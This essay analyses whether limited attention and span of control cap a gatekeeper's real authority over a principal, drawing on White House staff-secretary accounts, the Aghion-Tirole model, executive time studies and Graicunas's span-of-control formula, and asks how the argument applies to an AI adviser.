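# Attention Limits and Span of Control as a Cap on a Gatekeeper's Power

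## What a gatekeeper does and the claim about attention

A gatekeeper decides which people, papers and options reach someone in authority, and in what form. The person in authority, called the principal, has the formal power to decide but relies on others for the information behind the decision. Ministers have private secretaries, and the President of the United States has a chief of staff, as well as an office that does little but handle paper. None of these people can sign a bill or command a ship, but Cohen and Walcott report in *The Office of the Chief of Staff* that many White House chiefs see their job as second in importance only to the president's.

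One proposed limit on that influence is attention, since a person can read only so much in a day. If gatekeepers can shape only what they have time to read, much of what is sent to the principal gets past them unchanged, which limits their power. This limit may not apply to an AI adviser, meaning an AI system that informs or recommends but has no formal power to decide, because it does not tire and can write many briefings at once. Whether this reasoning holds depends in part on how gatekeepers spend their time, which former White House officials have described in some detail.

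### The route of a decision memo

A decision memo is a short paper that presents the president with a question, the options, and the advisers' views. *The Office of the Staff Secretary* (Tenpas and Hult, 2024) reproduces an account of a decision memo's path by Jerry Jones, who was staff secretary to Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. The staff secretary is in charge of the paper that enters and leaves the Oval Office.

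Jones's example starts in the Domestic Council, which was then the White House body for domestic policy. One of its officers drafts a memo that recommends a decision, usually with four or five choices and perhaps some subchoices. The drafter already has a good deal of power, because a president who reads every line of the memo will still not learn of an option the drafter left out.

Barack Obama's economic advisers left an option out of a 2008 memo to him on how much the government should spend to revive the economy. Obama had not yet taken office, so no staff secretary handled the memo. According to The New Republic's *So Obama Sees the Romer Memo, Then What?*, Christina Romer, soon to be the chief White House economist, had estimated that a full recovery by 2011 would take $1.7 to $1.8 trillion. Scheiber's *The Memo that Larry Summers Didn’t Want Obama to See* gives the range that reached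 Obama as about $550 billion to just under $900 billion. According to The New Republic's account, quoted in emptywheel's *Christina Romer’s Evidence Based Economics*, Lawrence Summers, Obama's top economic adviser, at first let Romer expect a $1.2 trillion option in the memo. Less than a day before the memo was due, he told her that he was inclined to strike that option. The conversation with Obama then centered on two figures, roughly $600 billion and roughly $850 billion.

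People disagree about how much this mattered. According to Slate's *Why $1.8 Trillion Was Never on the Table* (2012), Summers wanted to win an argument against colleagues who worried about the financial markets, and thought a lower request had a better chance. The journalist Jonathan Chait, quoted in The New Republic, replied that the real decision lay with a few senators, who were pushing the cost down anyway. So the episode is good evidence that someone at the drafting stage can remove an option, but rather weak evidence that the removal changed the law.

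In a working White House, the draft goes to the staff secretary, who circulates it for comment. Jones would send it to the budget office, the National Security Council staff, the economic advisers and anyone else he thought ought to see it. He worked from a checklist and set a deadline, such as close of business two days later. By his account, the staff secretary had almost total authority over who received the paper. He wanted each proposal to go to its "natural enemy", because an office that dislikes an idea will look hardest for its flaws. But the same authority lets a staff secretary leave an idea's harshest critic off the list, or set a deadline too short for a thorough review. The lists can be long. A "FOR REVIEW" e-mail about a State Department declaration on religious freedom, published by the Department of Justice, went to at least a dozen named officials and a group address, with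 the staff secretary copied.

The comments come back to the staff secretary, who has to turn them into something a president will read. James Cicconi, who held the post under George H. W. Bush, checked whether a memo's author had dealt with each comment and could overrule an author who had not. He also noticed that advisers who had argued hard in a meeting were milder in writing, and he would call them to ask why the memo left out what they had said. The staff secretary then writes a cover note. One former staff secretary told Tenpas and Hult about condensing six or seven pages to a single small sheet that gave the main issue, the decision required, and each adviser's position. Nixon's staff secretaries had a few sentences for their summaries. A summary that short leaves out nearly everything, and a hurried reader may read no further, so one careless or unfriendly phrase about an adviser's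 view can undo several pages of argument. Unsurprisingly, the Center for Presidential Transition's job description, *Staff Secretary*, includes a requirement that the holder have no policy agenda.

The chief of staff or a deputy also reviews the paper. Andrew Card, who did this as deputy chief under the elder Bush, said in an interview that the staff secretary checked for consistency of policy and language, while he asked whether the president needed the paper that day. If not, the paper waits or someone lower down settles the matter. During the Gulf War, the staff secretary would hold back an office's think piece if its subject had no near-term bearing, even if the office was proud of it. According to Cohen and Walcott, staff are most tempted to slip in their own interests when they frame the decision and describe the options. Nearly all the former officials whose interviews they draw on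 thought a chief of staff must be an "honest broker" who passes on every side fairly, a norm they would have less reason to stress if it were hard to break.

Last, a gatekeeper can control how and when papers reach the president's desk. Jon Huntsman, another of Nixon's staff secretaries, sorted papers into coloured folders, with red for those that needed immediate action. Cicconi learned by trial and error to save long analyses for the weekend. If he sent Bush a dense memo on Middle East strategy midweek, Bush would read and understand it. If he sent the same memo to Camp David on a Saturday, it would come back with extensive notes in the margin, and perhaps with a memo from Bush in reply.

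In August 2017, two memos to Donald Trump's staff set out how material would reach him. According to The New York Times' *Kelly’s new mission*, everything for the president, including news articles, had to go first to the staff secretary for vetting and then to the chief of staff for approval. Axios' *John Kelly cuts down on Infowars, Charles Johnson stories* reported that these two people would review every document that reached his desk. Trump still watched television and posted on Twitter without going through them. Earlier presidents had also received some material outside the official process. Under the elder Bush, for example, some highly confidential national security matters went directly to the president. White House staff call it an end run when someone gets a person or a paper to the president without going through the gatekeeper. According to Cohen and Walcott, one telltale sign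 is paper in the president's outbox that never went through the inbox.

### Authority, coverage and the limits of one person

The president still has formal authority, the right to decide, but someone else can have real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Cicconi reckoned that he made a hundred significant decisions a day, and that the chief of staff never overruled him in two years. Whenever he or the chief settled a matter the president never saw, they had real authority over it. Economists have a formal model of how different people can come to hold the two kinds of authority. In the argument below, a gatekeeper's "power" means real authority.

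An information flow is any route by which facts or arguments reach the principal, such as a memo, a meeting, a telephone call or the morning news. To shape a flow is to select, order, summarise, frame or delay what it carries before the principal sees it, as Jones, Cicconi and Card did for the president. Coverage is the share of all flows that a gatekeeper can examine and shape.

In the Obama years, the White House correspondence office took in about 100,000 e-mails, 10,000 letters, 3,000 telephone calls and 1,000 faxes a day, by its director's count. Staff, interns and volunteers marked several hundred messages as samples, and the director chose ten of those for the president's evening reading, fewer than one in ten thousand of the messages received. The director made the final choice of the ten, but for almost every other message the effective gatekeeper was whoever opened it.

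One person's coverage of the mail is therefore tiny by number, but power depends on coverage by weight, which counts each item by its importance. Most letters to a president have no bearing on any decision, while a single memo may settle whether there is a war. A staff secretary who sees every decision memo and no letters may have very high coverage by weight despite low coverage by number.

The attention limit is how much one person can read and judge in a given time. A fourteen-hour day with no meetings, meals or telephone calls would leave a little over eight minutes for each of Cicconi's hundred decisions. Raul Yanes, who did the job in George W. Bush's second term, spent roughly 40 per cent of his time clearing and checking speeches. When Huntsman resigned, he told his chief of staff that one man should never do such work.

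Span of control is the number of subordinates one person directly supervises, or can supervise effectively. According to the White House Transition Project (2017), law and budget restrict a president to 25 assistants, 25 deputy assistants and around 70 special assistants, or about 120 senior staff in all. Marlin Fitzwater, press secretary to Ronald Reagan and the elder Bush, thought a chief of staff really manages about twenty people. Span of control, which concerns people, is connected to coverage, which concerns flows, because a gatekeeper who runs out of hours will ask others to read for them and can supervise only so many readers.

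### The argument in six premises

We can use these terms to state the claim about attention as an explicit argument. It has six premises, although (4) and (6) are inferences from the ones before them.

1. A gatekeeper can shape only the information flows that he or she attends to.
2. One person can attend to only a small share of those flows.
3. Delegation extends the gatekeeper's reach, but only with control loss: part of what a superior intends disappears each time work passes down a level.
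4. So many flows escape the gatekeeper, and this substantially caps the gatekeeper's power.
5. An AI adviser lacks this limit.
6. So human precedents understate the power that an AI adviser could have.

Premise 1 is not quite a truism. A chief of staff who limits everyone to a single page shapes every memo in the building, including those he or she never opens. The advisers who softened their views on paper under Cicconi did so though no one had asked them to. Rules and anticipation both extend a gatekeeper's influence beyond what he or she reads. If they extend it far enough, the attention limit is a weaker cap than it seems.

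The problem with premise 2 concerns weight. The premise is plainly true of the 114,000 messages a day, but much less obviously true of decision memos, since the 2017 procedure assumed that two people could get through all of them.

Premise 3 has some support from inside the White House. Card said the staff secretary's job was too much work for one person but impossible to delegate. Two deputies once tried to split the incoming mail into foreign and domestic, but gave up almost at once because the subjects overlapped and so much of the material was urgent. But the correspondence office delegated the sorting of letters to volunteers on an enormous scale. Perhaps sorting can be delegated well, while judgement about what a president needs to see cannot. These anecdotes come from one building and cannot establish how large the loss is.

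Even if all three hold, (4) also requires that the flows that escape make a difference to the principal. A newspaper story that contradicts the briefing checks the gatekeeper only if the president reads it and finds it at least somewhat credible.

The step to (6) also assumes that limited attention was what limited human gatekeepers' power. Suppose a chief of staff could read everything, but the president would dismiss them on discovering one slanted memo. The extra reading would add very little real authority, and an AI adviser with unlimited reading time might be in the same position. Human precedents would then be a fair guide after all.

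The main rival view is that most of the limits on a gatekeeper's power come from other checks. This is because that power is "proximate and derivative", as a former White House aide puts it in Just Security's *New Year Thoughts on the Role of Chief of Staff*, and extends only as far as the principal's confidence, however much the gatekeeper has time to read. A different objection, to premise 5, is that AI systems are also limited in how much they can take in and what they get right, so an AI adviser would replace the human ceiling with another one.

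## How scarce attention both creates and limits a gatekeeper's power

A gatekeeper's power comes from choosing what the principal reads, which someone has to do because the principal cannot read everything. But the gatekeeper cannot read everything either, and it is hard to steer a decision with papers one has never seen. Premises 1 and 2 concern only the gatekeeper's limited attention. How much that limit matters depends partly on how little the principal knows.

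Gerald Ford learned from experience how scarce a president's attention is. In an interview quoted by Cohen and Walcott, he said that he started out without an effective chief of staff "and it didn't work". He said a president needs "a filter", someone the president trusts completely and who is almost an alter ego.

### What the reader of a summary cannot check

Herbert Simon's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) gives a general reason for needing filters. Information uses up its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints extracts in which Simon adds that most of the burden of information falls on recipients. When someone copies a memo to twelve officials, all twelve have to read it. Senders therefore have little reason to hold back, and a gatekeeper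 who learns to read faster may receive more.

Simon also argued that a filter, whether a computer or a new office, relieves the rest of the organisation only if it takes in more of what others used to receive than it puts out, or in his words "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks". A staff secretary who turns seven pages into one sheet easily meets this condition. But to check the sheet, the president would need the pages he no longer has to read, and a gatekeeper who sent them all up as well would save him no time. So it is very hard to benefit from a filter without giving some power to the person who does the filtering.

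March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, call the underlying process uncertainty absorption, in which someone draws conclusions from evidence and passes on only the conclusions. The recipient can't check the evidence, and so in effect has to judge the person who summarized it. For example, an analyst might read forty cables from an embassy, some of which contradict each other, and report that the foreign government will probably fall by spring. The next official might drop "probably" to save space. The president could then ask whether the analyst is usually right, but could not weigh the cables again, and might not know that any of them pointed the other way.

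This account of how summaries give power to the people who write them is plausible, but its fame doesn't show how strong the effect is. *An Empirical Assessment of the Influence of March and Simon's Organizations*, a review of how later scholars used the book, found very few attempts to test its claims against evidence.

Russell Ackoff's *Management Misinformation Systems* disputes the assumptions that managers mainly lack relevant information and that they need to know only how to use an information system, not how it works. The second objection also applies to people who filter information. A president who does not know how the staff secretary chooses papers cannot tell a quiet week from one in which the staff secretary held papers back.

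### Who decides when the principal is busy

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model the two shortages together. A principal and an adviser face at least three projects that look identical at the start. Some would turn out very badly, so neither wants to pick one blindly. Each can put effort into learning the projects' payoffs. The principal succeeds with probability E and the adviser with probability e, and whoever succeeds learns the payoffs of all the projects.

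If the principal learns the facts, she picks the project that is best for her and does not need the adviser. If only the adviser learns them, he recommends the project that is best for him. She accepts because his favourite is at least tolerable to her on average, while guessing could be disastrous. If neither learns anything, they do nothing.

So the adviser effectively decides when he knows the facts and the principal does not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. The term 1 − E reflects the principal's shortage of attention, and the adviser's own shortage keeps e below 1. If e is 0.5 and the principal becomes busier, so that E drops from 0.6 to 0.2, the adviser's real authority, or share of decisions, doubles from 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, although he knows no more than before.

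| Principal learns the facts (E) | Adviser learns the facts (e) | Principal decides | Adviser decides | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

An adviser who always learned the facts would decide four times in ten under the attentive principal, which is as often as an adviser who learns them only half the time decides under the busy one. Better knowledge can never raise the adviser's share of decisions above 1 − E, so a principal who keeps herself informed limits even an adviser who knows everything.

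These shares also overstate the harm an adviser can do, because he and the principal often want the same thing. In the simplest version of the model, one project is best for both of them with probability α. The probability that the adviser gets a result the principal would not have chosen is therefore (1 − E)e(1 − α). If he decides four times in ten and α is 0.9, that probability is only 4 per cent.

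The table holds e fixed, but in the model the adviser chooses how hard to work. He works until (1 − E)b = g′(e), where b is the value to him of his favourite project and g′(e) is the burden of a little more effort. His effort benefits him only when the principal does not overrule him, so he works harder as E falls. If e rose from 0.5 to 0.7 when E fell to 0.2, his share of decisions would be 0.56 rather than 0.4.

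For this reason, Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in overloading a principal, since her subordinates find out more even though she loses control. When they give her many subordinates, each gets less of her attention as the number grows. The best size for the organisation always leaves her overloaded, meaning that it hires past the point at which another subordinate would be worth the attention he takes up if everyone's effort stayed the same. Having too much to do makes her promise not to interfere believable, whereas she could always go back on a promise to take time off by returning to the office.

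The model omits part of a gatekeeper's role. Its adviser finds things out and makes proposals, whereas a gatekeeper also handles the papers from which the principal would learn the facts for herself, and so can lower E directly. Aghion and Tirole come closest to this when they let the adviser decide whether to share information that would make the principal's own inquiries easier. If the principal learns the facts, the adviser gets on average a fraction β of what his favourite project is worth to him. If she does not, he gets the full value with probability e. He therefore gains from helping her only if β is greater than e.

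With β at 0.6, for instance, an adviser whose e is 0.5 would share the information and one whose e is 0.7 would withhold it. The more reliably an adviser learns the facts, the closer his interests have to be to the principal's before he has any reason to help her check them. Hiring a better-informed gatekeeper may therefore not solve the problem. A real adviser may also share out of honesty or fear of dismissal, but this part of the model includes neither motive.

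Aghion and Tirole also suggest that an adviser's authority is likely to be greatest on less important matters. A superior who deals with many subordinates over time may want a reputation for overruling them only on important matters, so that they keep working on the rest. That would fit the hundred decisions a day that James Cicconi, the elder Bush's staff secretary, estimated he made. Urgency also helps the adviser, because a principal with little time checks briefly or not at all. Simon's father had taught him to guard against this with the rule "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." A proposal's late arrival may also be a clue that the adviser has something to hide.

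All of this is difficult to test because real authority is hard to measure. One could count how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates will not propose what they expect to be refused. Cicconi's chief of staff never overruled him in two years, which could mean that Cicconi had a great deal of authority or that he was good at guessing what his chief would accept.

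### How much one gatekeeper can read

A gatekeeper's own reading time limits how much they can review. Suppose a gatekeeper reads for six hours a day and spends three minutes on each item. They get through 120 items, which is 12 per cent if 1,000 arrive each day. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the time spent per item. At one minute an item the gatekeeper covers 36 per cent, and at ten minutes under 4 per cent.

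Most people, though, would glance at everything and read only what seemed important. A ten-second glance at each of the 1,000 items takes about two hours and 47 minutes, which leaves enough time to read 64 of them properly, or about 6 per cent. Whether premise 2 is true therefore depends on whether a glance counts as attending to an item. A glance is enough to delay a paper or send it to the wrong office, but not to rewrite its argument.

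Six hours of reading is a lot by the standard of chief executives. Porter and Nohria (2018), in *How CEOs Manage Time*, tracked 27 heads of large companies around the clock for 13 weeks. Their assistants coded the executives' time in 15-minute blocks (Fortune, *iPhone China Tariff, Microsoft ICE, Time Management*, 2018). The executives worked 9.7 hours on an average weekday (Becker's Hospital Review, *How CEOs manage time*) and had about 37 meetings a week, which took up 72 per cent of their working time (Associations Now, *CEOs Time-Strapped, Not Always Time-Savvy*, 2018).

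This leaves about 2.7 hours a weekday for everything else. An executive who spent all of it reading, at three minutes an item, would get through 54 items, or about 5 per cent of 1,000. The true figure must be lower, because telephone calls and thinking also take up some of that time.

These people were principals, so the study is better evidence about E than about e. It also shows that a budget based on paper misses a large part of the problem. BloombergQuint's *CEOs Have to Go to Lots of Meetings* reports that they worked an average of 62.5 hours a week, so meetings took about 45 of those hours. Nobody can skim a meeting, so a gatekeeper who wanted to hear everything such an executive hears would have to spend about 45 hours a week in meetings before reading anything. Controlling who attends would take far less time, but the gatekeeper would not know what the attendees said.

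The list matters because the executives heard mostly from a narrow circle. They spent 55 per cent of their meeting time with senior people from their own companies, 3 per cent with customers and 1 per cent with suppliers. If the senior people leave out a fact, the executives have few other chances to hear it, at least in meetings.

A larger set of diaries suggests that principals divide their attention differently depending on who works for them. Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2012), in *Span of control and span of activity*, combined the organisation charts of 65 companies with detailed records of their chief executives' time. They found that chief executives with more people reporting directly to them spent more time with subordinates and more time in large meetings. Those with a chief operating officer, a deputy who runs the company from day to day, spent less time with insiders.

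Some principals seem to hire a deputy and then stop looking into matters themselves. In the model, E falls and the deputy gains real authority. The evidence is only a correlation, however, and companies that appoint such a deputy may differ in other ways from those that do not. A large meeting lets several people address the principal in front of one another, which makes it harder for any one of them to control what the principal learns.

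The later version of the paper, *Span of Control and Span of Attention* (2014), warns about evidence from memory. Executives on a Harvard course described how they spent their time quite differently from what the records showed. Former White House officials may be no more accurate, so a figure such as Raul Yanes's 40 per cent of his time on speeches is best taken as an estimate.

The time budget also assumes that a gatekeeper reads as well in the sixth hour as in the first. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Later experimenters found similar declines in other monitoring tasks, but they still disagree about whether the cause is exhaustion or boredom. If the cause is boredom, a gatekeeper might do rather better than Mackworth's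 watchers, because a pile of memos is more varied than a moving pointer.

A study of Israeli parole judges is closer to a gatekeeper's work but more disputed. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that the judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate recovered after a break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to win parole, tended to come at the end of a session. The judges' fatigue may therefore explain much less of the pattern than it first seemed.

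The evidence from the White House is only indirect. Cohen and Walcott count 26 chiefs of staff since 1969, with an average tenure of two years, and interpret this as a sign of stress and burnout. But chiefs of staff also leave because their president loses an election or becomes dissatisfied with them, and short tenures do not show whether their reading suffers by evening. It is reasonable to assume some decline over a long day, but any figure for it would be unreliable.

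Simon argued in an earlier paper, *Motivational and Emotional Controls*, that a person can attend to only a few things at once. Even a rested gatekeeper may therefore read two reports on the same day and fail to notice that together they mean something that neither means alone, and working longer hours would do little to prevent this.

### When a few papers are enough

A critic can accept all these figures and deny that they matter. Suppose only twenty of the 1,000 items bear on any important decision. A gatekeeper who can pick them out will read them in an hour. The gatekeeper will then have read only 2 per cent of the items but nearly all the important material, so the 980 unread items do not limit the gatekeeper's power at all.

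The objection is strongest for decision memos, because the drafting office states at the top that it wants a decision. This leaves the gatekeeper little searching to do.

Other important papers carry no label. If the gatekeeper could not tell the papers apart at all and read 120 of the 1,000, they would find between two and three of the twenty important ones on average, and any single decisive paper would have an 88 per cent chance of going unread. Real gatekeepers fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that, after a ten-second glance at each paper, the gatekeeper picks out 16 of the twenty important papers and mistakenly picks out 5 per cent of the others. That makes a pile of 65, almost exactly what the gatekeeper has time to read. If the gatekeeper mistakenly picks out 10 per cent of the others, the pile grows to 114. The gatekeeper then has time to read only 64 of them, in no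 particular order, and can expect to reach only nine of the important papers.

The hardest documents to pick out are those whose importance depends on something else, such as a routine report that matters only because of a cable that arrived the day before. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026), a paper about AI decision support, draws on research in which organisations often go wrong because nobody notices a problem or reports it to superiors, rather than because they analyse it badly. Such oversights limit the gatekeeper's power, because a gatekeeper cannot hold back or soften a warning without recognising it. But a hurried principal may not recognise it either, and a warning that goes unnoticed on the principal's desk does not check anyone's power.

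Unread papers get past a gatekeeper only if paper keeps moving unless someone stops it. Under the 2017 procedure in Donald Trump's White House, papers were supposed to wait until two officials had dealt with them. A gatekeeper who reads 12 per cent of what arrives under such a rule keeps the other 88 per cent from the president.

That effect is large, but it is a poor sort of power, because a gatekeeper who does not know what is in the backlog cannot use it to get one decision rather than another. A backlog also lowers E. The adviser in the model would respond by working harder, which raises e, but a gatekeeper who already spends every available hour reading cannot work harder. If e stays the same, more cases end with nothing done. The people whose papers are stuck will also complain or try to bypass the gatekeeper.

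A gatekeeper can do better by sorting papers by sender, which takes almost no reading. For example, the gatekeeper can send up everything from a friendly department today and hold everything from its rival until next week. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, list control systems and incentives among the things that guide attention inside organisations, and neither requires anyone to read each paper. So premise 1 is false if attending to a flow means reading its contents. It is more plausible as a claim about fine control, since a gatekeeper who has not read a paper can delay it but cannot choose which of its arguments the principal will see.

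Low coverage hurts a gatekeeper much more when the aim is to keep a fact from the principal than when it is to promote an idea. One well-placed memo may be enough to promote an idea, but a fact has to be stopped on every route. If a fact travels by three independent routes and the gatekeeper stops it on each with probability 0.9, the chance that it never reaches the principal is 0.9³, or about 0.73. With ten routes, the chance is about 0.35. In practice the routes are rarely independent, since one rule about who may see the president can close several of them. Even so, a gatekeeper with little time can suppress a fact held by one office far more easily than a fact that ten people know and might mention to the president.

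## What research on span of control shows

A gatekeeper who cannot read everything can delegate some of the reading, but someone then has to supervise the readers. Management writers have disagreed for a century about how many subordinates one person can supervise. If the limit were a small fixed number, such as five, assistants could extend a gatekeeper's coverage only a little before the office needed another layer of supervisors.

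### From a general's rule to a formula

In 1921 the British general Sir Ian Hamilton wrote that the average person can effectively handle between three and six others. The management consultant V. A. Graicunas quotes him at length in a 1933 article reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937). Hamilton reasoned that a boss who hands all his work to two experienced deputies will not have enough to do, while three will keep him fairly busy and six will give most bosses a ten-hour day. As a warning, he described a politician who took charge of munitions, gave seventeen subordinates direct access to himself, and nearly died of overwork while everyone else waited for him.

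Hamilton wanted groups of about three near the top of an organisation and about six at the bottom, because a superior can handle more people when each has less responsibility. He based this on military history and his own experience, according to *Span of Control* (Rogers, 1972), a monograph for the US Army War College.

Graicunas wanted a theoretical basis for the rule. He pointed out that most people can repeat back no more than about six digits after hearing them once, and he assumed this "span of attention" applied to other mental work. He also argued that supervisors underestimate their burden because they count their subordinates and forget the relationships among them.

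In his example, Tom supervises Dick and Harry. Graicunas counts six relationships:

- Tom deals with Dick alone, and with Harry alone (two direct relationships).
- Tom deals with Dick while Harry is present, and with Harry while Dick is present (two group relationships).
- Dick has a view of Harry, and Harry has a view of Dick (two cross relationships).

Group relationships count separately because Dick may behave differently in front of Harry. Cross relationships matter when Tom gives Dick and Harry a job to do together while he is away.

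The same reasoning works for any number of subordinates, n. There are n direct relationships. Each subordinate has a view of n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) cross relationships. In a group relationship, Tom deals with one subordinate while at least one other is present. For each subordinate he could be dealing with, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the others being present or absent, including one in which nobody else is there. Leaving that one out makes n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) group relationships. Since 2ⁿ⁻¹ equals 2ⁿ/2, the three kinds add up to n(2ⁿ/2 + n − 1).

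| Subordinates | Direct | Cross | Group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 7 | 7 | 42 | 441 | 490 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

Adding a fifth subordinate raises the total number of relationships by 56, from 44 to 100. The new subordinate has 20 of his own (one direct, four cross and 15 group), and his four colleagues gain nine each. The supervisor's working capacity grows by a quarter (Graicunas put it at 20 per cent), while the number of relationships grows by 127 per cent. Graicunas concluded that nobody should directly supervise more than five people, and most probably only four, unless the work is routine. He also thought that the figure for a group of twelve, 2,059 relationships per member, "explains many notorious military disasters", but he gave no examples.

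Graicunas's limit of four comes from his assumption that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the figures his formula gives for four subordinates. He also offers a lower count, which treats Dick and Harry's views of each other as one relationship and each gathering as one more. On that count, five subordinates have 10 cross and 26 group relationships, so the same ceilings would allow a fifth subordinate. His point about digits doesn't support a limit of four either, because if a mind could hold only six relationships, Tom could supervise only Dick and Harry.

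A more basic problem is that Graicunas counts possible relationships and, as Rogers points out, does not consider how often they occur or how serious they are. Suppose a supervisor with five subordinates sees each of them alone and holds one weekly meeting with all five. That meeting involves five of the 75 group relationships, one for the supervisor with each person while the other four are present. The other 70 may never happen. The attention a relationship takes is roughly how often it comes up multiplied by the minutes it needs each time, and for most of the 100 relationships that may be zero. Two subordinates who quarrel every morning could easily take up more of the supervisor's week than all the other relationships combined.

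Graicunas made an exception for routine work. Cross and group relationships create work for a supervisor only when subordinates' jobs affect one another, and at the lowest level of an organisation they often do not. If five clerks process their own forms and never need to confer, the supervisor has close to five relationships to manage. Graicunas extended the exception to some senior posts, such as the general commanding a British infantry division in the First World War. The general had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar brigades that had no regular dealings with one another.

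Lyndall Urwick, who edited the 1937 collection with Luther Gulick, included this condition in his rule. As Rogers quotes him, no superior can directly supervise more than five, or at most six, subordinates "whose work interlocks". This is a much weaker claim than a limit of five or six subordinates of any kind, because an office can often rearrange its work so that fewer jobs interlock.

### Gulick's caution and Simon's objection

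Gulick, an American scholar of public administration, was more careful than his co-editor. In his own essay for the collection, he wrote that nobody had studied the question well enough to "furnish a final answer". *A Blast at the Past* (Georgiou, 2013) lists the conditions Gulick thought mattered, which include limits on the executive, such as knowledge, time and energy, and features of the organisation. A supervisor can handle more people if their work is repetitive, easy to measure and similar, and if the organisation is well established and its people work close together. The span needs to be narrower if the organisation is changing or the supervisor is near the top.

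Herbert Simon, whose later work on scarce attention explains why leaders need filters, thought the principle of narrow spans was empty. *The Proverbs of Administration* (Simon, 1946) compares it to a proverb, because one can always find another that recommends the opposite. Its supporters say that efficiency improves when each superior has few subordinates. But it is just as plausible that efficiency improves when a matter passes through as few levels as possible before someone acts on it. An organisation of a given size cannot do both, because narrower spans require more levels.

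Simon illustrated this with two opposing proposals for a small health department, each of which sounds sensible until one reads the other. The first starts from a department where all eleven employees report to the health officer, who has to deal personally with details such as clinic treatments. It would put a medical officer in charge of the clinics and appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse, so that the health officer has time to plan. The second would abolish the posts of chief inspector and head nurse, on the grounds that such supervisory posts cause delay and keep well-trained people away from inspecting and nursing. Nine people would then report to the health officer.

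The drawbacks of narrow spans grow with an organisation's size. Meier and Bohte (2003), in *Span of Control and Public Organizations*, give the example of an organisation with 600 production workers. If each supervisor has four subordinates, it needs 202 supervisors in five layers: 150 for the workers, 38 for those supervisors, then ten, three and one. With five subordinates each, it needs 150 supervisors in four layers. By the same arithmetic, spans of ten would need 67 supervisors in three layers. Each layer adds some control loss. In the tallest version, two workers in different branches may also have to send a disagreement up through several officials before it reaches someone in charge of both, then wait for the answer to come back down.

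Simon accepted that an officer with too many subordinates has weaker control over each of them. He objected that the span-of-control principle did not specify the right number. Its supporters had proposed "three, five, even eleven" without explaining how they chose the number.

Georgiou argues that this criticism does not apply to Gulick, who had made the same complaint about missing evidence nine years earlier and never claimed that a single best number existed. In Georgiou's view, Simon wanted an answer that would hold everywhere, while Gulick thought the answer depended on the setting. Hammond, another defender of Gulick, had already concluded in 1990 that the two men did not really disagree about the number.

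This seems right as a reading of Gulick, but it does not answer Simon's practical question. Gulick's conditions indicate whether to widen or narrow a span, but not by how much, and they often conflict. For example, the head of a small policy office might have staff who all sit on one corridor, which favours a wide span, but who all do different work, which favours a narrow one.

*The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* puts both costs in the same units. Its mathematical model adds the wages of a hierarchy to the cost of delays in its decisions, and the best spans are those that minimise the total. These spans generally get wider towards the bottom, as Hamilton believed. As delay becomes more important than wages, the best spans at different levels become more alike, and they are equal if wages do not matter at all. The trade-off between Simon's two proverbs therefore has a solution,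 but it depends on what delay and staff cost in a particular office.

### What happens in real organisations

Company presidents did not follow the classical limits even when those limits were fashionable. Rogers cites a 1951 American Management Association survey of 141 companies in which the median president had eight or nine direct subordinates. More than half the presidents of the 100 largest companies had nine or more, and one had 24. In the sociologist Joan Woodward's study of British industrial firms, which Meier and Bohte summarise, the median chief executive had six. The supervisors of production workers in her mass-production firms had about 50 on average, and some had as many as 90.

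These figures show that wide spans are common, but not that the people at the top supervised all their subordinates closely. Some companies did not want close supervision. After the Second World War, the retailer Sears, Roebuck reorganised so that its key executives had more subordinates than they could watch, which forced the subordinates to take responsibility. Thirteen regional vice-presidents reported to the president, and each ran everything in his territory except purchasing. Aghion and Tirole later modelled a similar reason for overloading a principal.

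Sears also ran something close to an experiment on its store managers. Company policy favoured wide spans, but some managers had put intermediate supervisors between themselves and their staff. Sears moved these managers to stores with wide spans and sent managers who delegated freely to the stores with narrow ones, hoping that every store would end up with a wide span. The managers who delegated freely did remove the extra supervisors, but the others recreated the narrow spans of their old stores. Rogers attributes this to personality, though it could also have been habit or an accurate sense of how many people they could manage.

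Comparisons of span between organisations are less reliable than they look, because researchers define span differently. Ouchi and Dowling (1974), in *Defining the Span of Control*, found that different working definitions gave very different average spans and different correlations between span and other features of an organisation's structure. A researcher's choice of definition could therefore change a study's conclusions.

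Different ways of measuring span of control can give different figures for the same office. Suppose an office has a head, a deputy and twelve clerks, six of whom work half-time. If all the clerks report to the deputy, the organisation chart gives the head a span of one and the deputy a span of twelve. Dividing clerks by supervisors gives six, or four and a half if two half-time clerks count as one. Ouchi and Dowling still considered span of control useful as a measure of how close the contact is between superiors and subordinates, but none of these four figures measures that directly.

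Meier and Bohte's study has the most detailed evidence on public organisations. They tested Gulick's conditions on 678 Texas school districts with more than 500 students each, using records from 1994 to 1997. They measured span as a ratio of staff. Districts averaged 13.8 teachers for each school administrator, with a range from 3 to 30.5. They averaged 2.4 school administrators for each central office administrator, with a range from 0.2 to 11.3. A span of 0.2 would mean that five people supervised one, so these figures are staffing ratios rather than true spans of control, and part-time posts affect them.

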